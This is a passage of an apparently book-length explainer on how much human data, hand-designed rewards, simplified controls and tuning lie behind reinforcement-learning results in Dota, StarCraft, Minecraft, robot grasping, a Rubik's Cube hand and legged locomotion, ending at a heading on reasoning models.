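Berner and colleagues write that the program trained without any human gameplay data, but they note one exception in a footnote. When OpenAI varied the items for training, it chose new ones according to how often people bought them in real games. This is a tiny amount of human data compared with AlphaStar's 971,000 games. A good deal of human knowledge entered in other ways. For example, the standard item lists came from expert players' advice.

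OpenAI also changed the system while it was learning, making more than twenty major changes to the game, the network or its inputs over ten months. Each time, it transferred the learned weights to the new version, a process it called "surgery". Engineers adjusted the learning rate and other settings when progress slowed. Just before two matches against professionals in August 2018, both of which the program lost, they changed the learning rate so frantically that they later nicknamed the practice "designing skyscrapers". OpenAI credits the 2019 wins mainly to eight times as much training compute.

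Rerun tested how much this history mattered. It started from random weights, with the final design and a simple schedule of settings, and beat the original program in over 98% of games using about a fifth of the computation. The transfers themselves were therefore unnecessary for strong play, and probably held the original back. But the ten months had produced the final design, and Berner and colleagues say Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons they learned during that time.

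Even the order of the changes may have helped. In Rerun, where every item was available from the start, Divine Rapier made the program worse. This powerful weapon drops when its owner dies, and enemies can pick it up. OpenAI had introduced it to the original program late, when the heroes already shared their rewards equally. Berner and colleagues suspect this is why it caused no trouble the first time.

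### Later StarCraft agents

OpenAI retired its program from competition after the 2019 matches, but several groups followed up on AlphaStar. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent trained with imitation and a league on far less computation. It still learned from human games, but used 309,571 of them instead of 971,000. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing StarCraft II* (2021) notes that two early successors to AlphaStar saved resources but played only games in which both sides had the same race. That restriction removes much of the variety AlphaStar faced.

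The strongest claim comes from *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, 2023), which reports a superhuman program that is better than AlphaStar and was trained with orders of magnitude less computation. The comparison covers only Protoss against Protoss. If the result holds for other matchups, better league training can replace a great deal of computing power. Testing whether it can also replace the human games would require training such a league from random weights.

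## Minecraft diamonds: with and without human video

In Minecraft, the player explores a world of one-metre blocks and breaks them for materials to make tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining one requires an iron pickaxe. To make the pickaxe, the player has to chop wood, make planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine iron ore, build a furnace and smelt the ore. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Each new game has a different, randomly generated map, so a program can't memorise a route.

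OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), published in June 2022, learned from a huge collection of human video before it received any reward, and went on to obtain diamonds. DreamerV3, which researchers at DeepMind and the University of Toronto first published in January 2023, obtained them without using any human play.

### VPT: guessing the keys behind the video

Minecraft video is plentiful online, but it doesn't show which keys the player pressed, so a program can't directly copy the player's actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) got around this in four steps.

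1. They paid contractors $20 an hour to play while software recorded both the screen and every key press and mouse movement.
2. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labelling model, which looks at the frames before and after a given moment and works out what the player did. Because it can see what happened next, its task is much easier than deciding what to do. On recordings it had not seen, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
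3. They searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. After filtering out other game modes and pictures covered by logos or webcams, they had about 70,000 hours, which the model labelled.
4. They trained a policy to predict the labelled actions from past frames only.

The resulting policy could chop trees and sometimes make a crafting table, but it averaged 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After more imitation training, on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games, it made 2.5 times as many tables.

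OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with ten minutes per episode and a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Items near the end of the chain earned more. The team also penalised the policy for drifting from the one it had learned by imitation, as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. How far the program got depended heavily on where it started:

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Furthest progress |
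|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Imitation of all the video | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Further imitation of early-game video | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Same, without the penalty for drifting | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People given ten minutes and the same goal found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%. The program was about as good as they were at finding diamonds, but much worse at going on to make the pickaxe.

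Training from random weights failed because random play almost never collects even one log. A player already facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to get one. Baker and colleagues put the chance of doing this at random at $1/2^{60}$, about one in a billion billion, while all of the program's reinforcement learning took about 14 billion frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, by comparison, random play finds the first key once every half a million steps.

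The last row of the table resembles AlphaStar's results without its penalty. Baker and colleagues think that while the program learned to chop logs, it forgot skills from the video that it had not yet had a chance to use, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

The paid recordings were a small part of the human contribution. OpenAI spent about $90,000 on 4,500 hours of contractors' play for the whole project, and found that a labelling model trained on 100 hours, or $2,000 worth, would have done nearly as well. The 70,000 hours of online video would have cost $1.4 million at the same rate, but players had uploaded it for free. Many of OpenAI's search phrases were for tutorials, so some of these players were deliberately teaching beginners.

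### DreamerV3: practising inside a learned model

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with three parts, which all start from random weights and learn together while the program plays.

The first is a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. It compresses each observation into a short code, then predicts the next code from the current one and the action. It also learns to reconstruct the observation from the code, and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. MuZero also learns a model, but that model only has to predict what is useful for its search, not reconstruct the screen.

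The other two parts are an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. They learn from imagined play. The program takes a situation from its recorded experience, lets the actor choose actions and uses the world model to predict the consequences for up to 16 steps. At 20 steps per second, that is less than a second of Minecraft. The critic's estimates have to cover everything later, through the target

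$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 if it continues, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.997. $\lambda$ balances the critic's estimate against the rest of the imagined sequence. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher $R_t$ than the critic's estimate. In the real game, the actor acts without searching ahead.

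All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on one GPU. Because Minecraft runs take too long for extensive tuning, the team used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Hidden tuning is therefore less of a concern here than in most showcase results.

The algorithm also made a clear difference. Hafner and colleagues ran three established methods (PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow) in Minecraft, and tuned two of them for the game. The stronger ones got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

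Reward set the actor's goal, but the world model learned mostly by predicting what it would observe. On 14 other tasks, the team stopped either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from influencing the model's internal codes. Blocking reconstruction lowered performance much more. Learning from observations is a general method because it requires no knowledge of Minecraft and no human examples.

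### What people still supplied

The claim that DreamerV3 learned "without human data or curricula" is accurate, but people had made the game considerably easier to learn.

- Milestone rewards. The program earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of the 12 items in the chain, from the first log to the diamond itself. It also gained or lost 0.01 for each heart of health. The team didn't test whether the health term helped.
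- A menu of 25 actions. A human player crafts by dragging items around a grid with the mouse, whereas DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action. Its jump action also pressed the forward key, because jumping on the spot is rarely useful.
- Faster mining. Blocks broke within a few steps, so the program didn't have to learn to hold down a button.
- Extra information. Besides a 64 by 64 image, the program received a count of every item it was carrying, its health and hunger, and the largest number of each item it had held so far, which told it which milestones it had reached.
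- Repairs to the environment. By playing it themselves, the team found that episodes ended when the program broke diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond and collect the reward. They removed this rule.

The researchers call the milestone rewards sparse, and 12 points in up to 36,000 steps is few. But the rewards also mark the route, as a bonus for each correct turn did in the corridor with 20 forks. Because each reward comes only once per episode, the program can't collect it repeatedly, as the simulated cyclist did.

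The discount factor shows how much the program depended on these milestones. A reward 20 minutes away would count for $0.997^{24{,}000}$ of its value, or about $10^{-31}$. Faster mining shortens the time needed, but even a diamond five minutes away would count for less than a ten-millionth of its value. With a reward for the diamond alone, the program would have had practically no incentive to chop its first tree, even if it had already learned that doing so would lead to a diamond.

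Hafner and colleagues justify faster mining with a calculation similar to OpenAI's. If breaking a block takes 400 steps, a program choosing at random among 25 actions has about one chance in $10^{560}$ of doing it. For wood, 400 steps seems too high, since OpenAI's figure is 60, but even with 60 steps the chance is about one in $10^{84}$. They reasonably argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting. DQN's designers gave it a milder form of the same help by repeating each action for four frames.

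### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 returned to using human data but trained without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by OpenAI's contractors. The motivation for training without play is robotics, where letting a half-trained program experiment can be slow or dangerous.

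Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares this to language model training, which also starts with a large body of human data and then applies reinforcement learning to sequences the model generates.

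The program played from the ordinary screen image, using mouse and keyboard controls. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven. Reinforcement learning in the world model improved on imitation alone, and helped most with the hardest items.

People used events logged in the recordings to divide the job into 20 tasks for Dreamer 4, each with its own reward. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts specified which task to do next. This gave the program more help than a milestone reward would, because it didn't have to work out the order of the steps even when playing.

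Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than the version of VPT trained only by imitation, which got no further than sticks in most episodes. That figure is based on all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found, but OpenAI trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering. Compared with those hours, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data.

Key-press labels may be the part of the data that can be reduced with the least loss. The team trained the world model with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of image accuracy, its predictions kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another they kept all of it. The team didn't report how well a policy trained in that model would play.

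### What replaced the human video?

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 1,962 hours with key presses, 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours with key presses |
| Practice in the game | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Rewards | Each item towards a diamond pickaxe | 12 milestones | 20 separate tasks |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, one-step crafting, fast mining | Mouse and keyboard |
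| Episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% of episodes | Found in all 10 training runs | 0.7% of episodes |

DreamerV3 managed without human video partly because its designers had changed the controls. VPT had learned from video to hold down the attack button and to drag items around a crafting grid, and DreamerV3 didn't need to do either. Its designers write that an agent learning from scratch would find it impossible to discover block breaking at normal speed without some prior knowledge of how people use computers or a built-in remedy such as learned repetition of actions.

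The other algorithms tested in the DreamerV3 paper give a rough idea of how much the easier controls helped. OpenAI's program, when started from random weights, never learned to collect logs reliably, while established algorithms in DreamerV3's environment made iron pickaxes. The algorithms, rewards and amount of training differed, but the controls probably explain most of the difference in results. DreamerV3's better learning method accounts for the last step from iron pickaxe to diamond.

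Despite its head start from human video, VPT practised for about 140 times as long as DreamerV3. This doesn't mean that the video slowed learning, because VPT had harder controls and a third of the time per episode, and was also trained to make a diamond pickaxe. The measures of success differ too. A DreamerV3 training run counts as a success if it finds even one diamond, which is much easier than finding diamonds in a fifth of all episodes, as VPT did.

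The hardware comparison is also loose. Hafner and colleagues compare their use of one GPU for nine days with VPT's use of 720 GPUs for the same time. But OpenAI's figure covers only the imitation training of a model with 500 million parameters. OpenAI used a smaller model for reinforcement learning, and its GPUs were an older type.

All three programs needed rewards or tasks for the intermediate items, so none of them shows that a reward for the diamond alone would be enough.

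### Programs that already know about Minecraft

More recent work has mixed these kinds of help. For a 15-minute version of the diamond task, *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) describes a controller that combines a world model and milestone rewards with an imitation loss.

Language models can play Minecraft without any reward in the game. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon one paragraph of instructions and no milestones, curriculum or plan. The goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, a much longer task than finding a diamond. The agents wrote short programs to control their characters. They had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

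The model had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, so it presumably knew the steps that the other programs' designers had to reward one by one. Its controls were also even easier than DreamerV3's. The agents used Mineflayer, a software library that let them order actions such as walking to a point or crafting an item, with an add-on that planned routes. Mineflayer also gave them exact data on nearby blocks, including those behind solid rock, which helps considerably in finding diamonds. The result comes from a single run on Easy difficulty, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

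## Robots: simulators, many-part rewards and human motion

Games come with rules for winning, and often with a score. A robot learning to walk has neither, so a person has to write its reward. Practising on a physical robot is slow, and trial and error can damage the machine. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) point out that this makes it very difficult to tune an algorithm's settings on a real robot. They developed a method that needs little tuning and used it to teach a real four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk. Most researchers instead train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot, so somebody has to build a simulator good enough for the policy to work outside it.

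### Grasping with a success-or-failure reward

Google's QT-Opt is one of the few well-known robot systems that learned from real experience with a nearly sparse reward. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes seven robot arms that learned to pick objects out of bins. Each had a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. The reward was 1 if the arm ended an attempt holding an object above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. To check whether it was holding anything, the robot photographed the bin, dropped whatever was in its gripper and took a second photograph. If the pictures differed enough, it had been holding something. The robots could therefore score their own attempts day and night.

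QT-Opt uses a version of the Q-learning that DQN used for Atari games. DQN had at most 18 joystick actions to compare, but a robot arm has too many possible movements to compare them all. QT-Opt therefore samples 64 movements, keeps the six with the highest estimated values, samples another 64 similar to those six, and chooses from the new set.

The team tested it on objects that the robots had not seen in training:

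| Method | Training data | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | 580,000 recorded grasps | 87% |
| QT-Opt | The same, plus 28,000 grasps made while the final policy was learning | 96% |
| Earlier method | 900,000 grasps from its own project | 78% |
| Earlier method | 400,000 of QT-Opt's grasps | 67% |

The earlier method chose each movement for its chance of leading immediately to a successful grasp, and did not plan any preparation. QT-Opt learned to prepare by knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and by breaking up a block puzzle that was too wide for the gripper. It succeeded on the puzzle in 19 of 24 attempts, compared with 13 of 24 for the earlier method. When the team pushed a tennis ball out of the gripper's way, QT-Opt followed and caught it in 28 of 38 attempts, while the earlier method did so in 4 of 25. Nobody had rewarded pushing, separating or chasing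 objects, so these are good examples of abilities that arose from a simple reward.

People had to get the learning started, because random movements almost never pick anything up. Kalashnikov and colleagues wrote a script that chooses a random spot, lowers the open gripper, closes it and lifts, which works 15–30% of the time. Once the learned policy succeeded half the time, it took over data collection. The main text says that data collection began with the script, but an appendix says that the real robots began with a grasping model from the earlier project. In simulation, both starting methods led to the same final performance.

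This head start resembles the weak inclination towards the correct turns that made the 20-fork corridor solvable. But the script's data alone was not enough. In a simulated test, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained QT-Opt on 300,000 steps of experience from the script and got 20% success. The same amount from a half-trained policy gave 37%, and an even mixture of the two gave 86%. The script always lowered the arm, closed the gripper and raised the arm again, so a learner trained only on the script's attempts had little evidence about what happens when an arm does something else.

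The robots lost 0.05 points for every step before the end of an attempt, so the paper's claim that they received no reward shaping isn't quite right. In a test with camera images only, this penalty raised success from 53% to 63%. Telling the network the gripper's height and whether it was open raised success from 53% to 70%. The team also chose about 1,000 varied objects for training, swapped them every four hours during business hours, and used simulated robots to choose many of the settings.

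None of this contains much knowledge about how to grasp a particular object. QT-Opt is better evidence than most robot results that simple rewards can produce complex behaviour. But the task is short, at most 20 steps per attempt, and a crude script already succeeds up to 30% of the time. A success-or-failure reward would give far less guidance on a job that takes thousands of steps.

### A hand trained in thousands of different worlds

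In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. All the training took place in simulation, where the hand accumulated about 13,000 years of experience over several months (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019).

A simulator never matches reality exactly. It may have slightly wrong values for the friction of the fingertips or the delay in the motors, and a policy can come to depend on those errors. Domain randomisation deals with this by changing the simulator's physics from one attempt to the next, so that only a policy that copes with the whole range does well. In an earlier project, OpenAI's engineers had chosen the ranges by hand and adjusted them over months of tests on the robot. For the cube, the team automated that job. Automatic domain randomisation, or ADR, works like this:

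1. Each property of the simulator, such as friction, starts at a single value based on measurements of the real robot.
2. From time to time, the program sets one property to the top or bottom of its current range and picks the other properties at random from theirs.
3. It counts how many goals the policy achieves under those conditions, and averages the counts once it has enough of them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, it widens the range at that end. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.

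By the end of training, the ranges had widened to 6–14 metres per second squared for gravity (it is about 9.8 on Earth) and 4.9–6.6 centimetres for the width of the cube.

ADR is a curriculum, since the policy meets harder conditions only when it can handle the easier ones. The team tested whether this mattered by training policies on a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. The policies that faced wide ranges of conditions from the start learned more slowly than the one whose ranges grew.

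On the real hand, a policy trained with ADR reached an average of 13.3 targets in a row, compared with 2.7 for one trained equally long with the manually chosen ranges. This comparison slightly favors ADR, because the engineers had tuned their ranges for an older version of the robot and simulator, on which a policy had averaged 18.8, and did not retune them for the new one. But ADR saves engineers that retuning, and a much longer run with ADR averaged 32.

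People still built the simulator and decided which properties to vary. They measured how the real hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated tendons to match. They modelled the cube as 26 pieces and rounded the edges, because sharp corners made the cube too hard to turn. They also reinforced the real hand, added rubber to its fingertips and manually set limits on its motors.

The reward had three parts. The hand earned reward for bringing the cube closer to the current goal, earned 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. The first part resembles potential-based shaping, since the hand gains nothing by moving the cube towards the goal and back.

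Training on so many versions of physics led the policy, which had a memory, to adapt during an attempt. In simulation, it became faster at flipping the cube, eventually taking about 4 seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first one took. When Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually became less common as the policy adjusted. They could also tell from the contents of its memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The reward included no term for adapting, but the variety of the simulated worlds made it useful.

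### Did the hand solve the cube?

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves and gave the hand a list of subgoals. Each subgoal was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The hand turned only the top face because the others were much harder to turn. Reinforcement learning taught the hand to carry out these steps with its fingers.

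The team tested each policy ten times on one sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is physically as hard as solving a scrambled one.

| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
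| ADR, months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months (best policy) | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

Completing half of the sequence corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. Almost every cube needs fewer than 26, so the full sequence is close to the worst case. The hand is also considerably more skilled than its low success rate suggests. If a hand had a 96% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would finish all 43 steps only about 17% of the time.

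In every test, cameras located the cube and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. For most tests, OpenAI also used a modified commercial cube that reported the angles of its faces by Bluetooth. For the camera-only tests, the team cut a corner from each centre sticker so the vision network could detect which way a face had turned.

Gary Marcus, who had earlier objected to DeepMind's claims about AlphaGo, called OpenAI's announcement misleading in a tweet that the newsletter Normcore Tech reproduces. *Cube Controversy* lists the critics' main points: the solver was more than a decade old and involved no learning, and the cube had sensors inside it. Marcus called the work impressive but thought a title about "manipulating" the cube would have been more accurate.

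Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reports part of the exchange that followed. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI acknowledged that results were weaker without the sensors and blamed the vision system's limits. He replied "Not true Gary" when Marcus said the success rate without sensors was zero on a fully scrambled cube.

The published results support Marcus on this point, though ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate was exactly zero. A hand with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Zaremba may have been thinking of the easier version, which the hand completed in two of ten attempts with cameras.

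The paper itself is clear that the problem was sensing and control, not finding the moves, which the solver did. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* notes that the blog post made the same distinction. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* defends OpenAI, arguing that controlling the hand is a much greater achievement than solving the puzzle. That seems right, but it is also a reason to choose a title about the hand.

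The division of labour also made learning far easier. The cube has 43 quintillion arrangements, so a hand rewarded only for a finished cube would essentially never have received a reward. OpenAI instead had it practise random turns and flips and rewarded it after each one.

### Simple rewards on difficult ground

DeepMind tried a different approach to walking in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). Heess, TB and colleagues observed that researchers usually craft the reward for walking carefully, and that small changes to it can produce unexpected results. They suspected that this sensitivity was a kind of overfitting. Many odd ways of moving work on a flat floor, so small details of the reward determine which one the learner adopts. Hurdles, gaps and slopes should rule out more of them.

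Researchers trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid) on obstacle courses that changed with every attempt. The main reward was for moving forward. The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, with no reward for either action.

The reward was simple but had several terms. All three bodies were penalised slightly for effort. The walker also lost reward if its torso left a set range of heights and angles, the other two lost reward for straying from the centre of the track, and the humanoid received a bonus for every moment it stayed up. Heess and colleagues took most of these terms from earlier work and did not change them to get particular behaviours. The learners received measurements of the ground ahead, and the network processed these separately from information about the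 body, which greatly sped up learning.

The experiment is good evidence that a varied environment can replace much of the reward design. But people designed that environment too, choosing to include hurdles, which encourage jumping, and platforms, which encourage crouching. They also found that the simulated bodies learned faster on courses that got harder towards the end than on courses of constant difficulty.

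The reward for forward progress did not specify how the humanoid should move. In DeepMind's video of the results, it runs with its arms flailing. Flailing does no harm in a simulator as long as the humanoid keeps moving, but on a real robot it would waste energy and could break something.

### Nine terms for a robot that has to walk outside the simulator

A team at ETH Zurich and the chip maker NVIDIA trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, and ran it on the real machine. The reward in Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is fairly typical and relatively short:

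| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded horizontal velocity | $\phi(v^*_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 |
| Matching the commanded turning speed | $\phi(\omega^*_z - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 |
| Moving up or down | $-v_z^2$ | 4 |
| Rolling or pitching | $-\lVert \omega_{xy} \rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Accelerating and moving the joints | $-\lVert \ddot q \rVert^2 - \lVert \dot q \rVert^2$ | 0.001 |
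| Using torque in the joints | $-\lVert \tau \rVert^2$ | 0.00002 |
| Changing the target joint positions | $-\lVert \dot q^* \rVert^2$ | 0.25 |
| Collisions | $-n_{\text{collision}}$ | 0.001 |
| Keeping each foot in the air | $\sum_f (t_{\text{air},f} - 0.5)$ | 2 |

$v$ and $\omega$ are the velocity and rotation of the robot's body, $q$ is the joint positions, and $\tau$ is the torques. Asterisks mark commanded values. The function $\phi(x) = e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2 / 0.25}$ equals 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly as the error grows. All the weights are multiplied by the length of a time step.

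Suppose an operator tells the robot to walk at 1 metre per second. If the robot stands still, the first term gives $e^{-4}$, or about 2% of its maximum. At half the commanded speed it gives 37%, and at 90% of that speed it gives 96%. If the body also bounces at half a metre per second, the third term subtracts $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, as much as the first term gives for a perfect match. The weight on torque is tiny, but torques are large numbers and the formula squares them, so twelve joints using 40 newton-metres each would subtract 0.38.

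Only the first two terms describe the task, which is to go where the operator directs. The next two keep the body steady. Rudin and colleagues added the following four for smoother, more natural motion, and the last for longer steps, which they say look better. The robot loses points when a foot spends less than half a second in the air, which discourages a rapid shuffle.

The team did not remove the reward terms one at a time, so the paper doesn't show exactly what each one prevents. They do report that before they found good weights, the robot often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. These gaits earned reward in the simulator, but the team had to tune the weights to get a policy that respected all their constraints and could run on the real robot.

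The same reward worked without changes on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm. For the A1, which weighs a quarter as much, the team lowered the torque penalty. The two-legged Cassie did not walk until the team added a reward for standing on one foot, which comes very close to describing how to walk. ANYmal's reward didn't specify a gait, yet the robot always learned to trot.

Rudin and colleagues found that starting on easy ground was essential. They assigned each simulated robot a type of terrain and a level of difficulty, as in a video game. Step heights increased from 5 to 20 centimetres across the levels, and slopes steepened from flat to 25 degrees. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8-metre square moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moved down. Robots that finished the top level went back to a random one, so that the policy would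 still work on easier ground.

The "minutes" in the title are real time. Training took under 20 minutes with 4,096 simulated robots learning in parallel, but those robots walked for about 34 days in total. The team also varied the friction of the ground, shoved the robots every 10 seconds and added noise to their sensors. A separate neural network imitated ANYmal's motors, which are hard to model. The real robot's map of the ground was still less accurate than the simulated one, and the team limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

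Fast training also makes it easier for people to experiment. Rudin and colleagues say they used their many training runs to reduce the set-up to its essentials. This may explain why the final reward is so tidy, but it also means that the 20-minute run followed a human search of unknown length.

### Information that only the simulator has

A simulator has exact values for the friction under each foot and the shape of the ground, but a robot outdoors does not. In their 2020 work on ANYmal, from which Rudin and colleagues adapted their terrain curriculum, Joonho Lee and colleagues first trained a teacher policy that received the simulator's exact information about the terrain, the friction and the forces on the feet. They then trained a student policy to produce the same actions from the recent history of the robot's joint and motion sensor readings. The student can learn, for instance, that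 a foot which stops earlier than expected has probably hit a step.

The teacher learned from reward, and the student learned by imitating the teacher, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate the moves its search had chosen. No human demonstrated anything, but people chose which hidden facts to reveal, and the method works only if a simulator can supply them.

OpenAI used hidden information more indirectly to train its robot hand. The policy received noisy estimates of the cube and fingertip positions, while the network that estimated future reward received the exact positions and velocities of everything in the simulation. OpenAI left that network out when it ran the policy on the real robot, just as AlphaStar used its opponent's hidden observations only in training.

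### Copying human motion

Natural movement is difficult to describe with penalties, and a backflip or a spinning kick is nearly impossible to describe that way. DeepMimic, a 2018 paper by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, instead rewards a simulated character at each moment for matching the joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass in a recording of a person. The team could add a separate reward for a task such as hitting a target.

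The recording also supplied starting positions. If every attempt at a backflip began on the ground, the character would have to discover a good jump before it could start learning to land. DeepMimic instead started attempts from random moments in the recording, including in mid-air. Without this, the character did not learn to complete the flip. Salimans and Chen also took starting positions from a human recording for Montezuma's Revenge.

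Matching one recording frame by frame leaves the character little freedom. Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a 2021 method from Peng and others, trains a second network to distinguish the character's movements from those in a collection of human recordings. The character earns reward for movements that this network classifies as human, and a separate reward for the task. It can then combine pieces of different recordings to suit the task. Designers still have to choose the recordings that define natural movement, but they no longer have to describe it themselves.

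Many of the athletic humanoid robots of recent years also learned from recordings of people. ASAP, a 2025 project by Tairan He and colleagues, taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate moves by famous athletes such as Cristiano Ronaldo. The team extracted the motion from videos of people, fitted it to the robot's body, and trained policies in simulation to follow it. They then ran the policies on the real robot, trained a model to correct the differences between simulated and real movement, and continued training the policies in the corrected simulator. Reinforcement learning solved the hard problem of keeping a heavy machine balanced through movements designed for a different body, but people supplied the movements.

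### How experts write rewards

The weights in a reward like ANYmal's usually come from trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The standard textbook, which Sutton co-wrote, advises that a reward should specify what the learner should achieve, not how, but few people seem to follow this advice.

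To see what trial and error leads to, the team watched 30 people with RL training design a reward for a very small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose a reward value for each of the agent's four possible states (hungry or not, thirsty or not), as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

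Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry, but 97% of the participants added shaping. In 53% of cases, the reward they submitted failed to encode the task, because a perfect learner would have done something else on at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant assigned these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
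| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink, and never go and eat, because the learner maximises the total over time and can collect 0.3 again and again. Ranking the situations by how good they are looks sensible, but it overlooks how rewards add up, the same mistake that sent the simulated cyclist round in circles. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned by ranking situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up.

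The team also found that people fit their rewards to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on easy layouts, 15 (68%) discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice when paired with a different standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the ranking of rewards under one discount factor was almost unrelated to their ranking under another. For two of the four algorithms tested, the best of 107 rewards the participants wrote was the plain one, without shaping.

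The problem was tiny, the sessions lasted an hour and nearly all the participants were students, so the percentages may not carry over to a robotics laboratory that spends months on one machine. A laboratory can also watch its robot and notice when it fails at the intended task. But a team that adjusts a reward for months has more opportunity to fit it to its own algorithm. Booth and colleagues point out that tuning a reward for the complete system, like other kinds of tuning, can make an ablation overstate a component's importance.

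## Reasoning models: what pretraining supplies before reinforcement learning starts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human writing, which produces a base model. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to turn base models into reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Most of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, because a program called a verifier can check the answers and issue the reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

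AlphaStar and VPT also learned from recordings of people before they received any reward, but their designers knew which recordings those were. Nobody knows exactly what is in the trillions of tokens a large language model is trained on. So when such a model begins to check its own work during reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether the reward taught it to do so or whether it had already picked up the habit from text.

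### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

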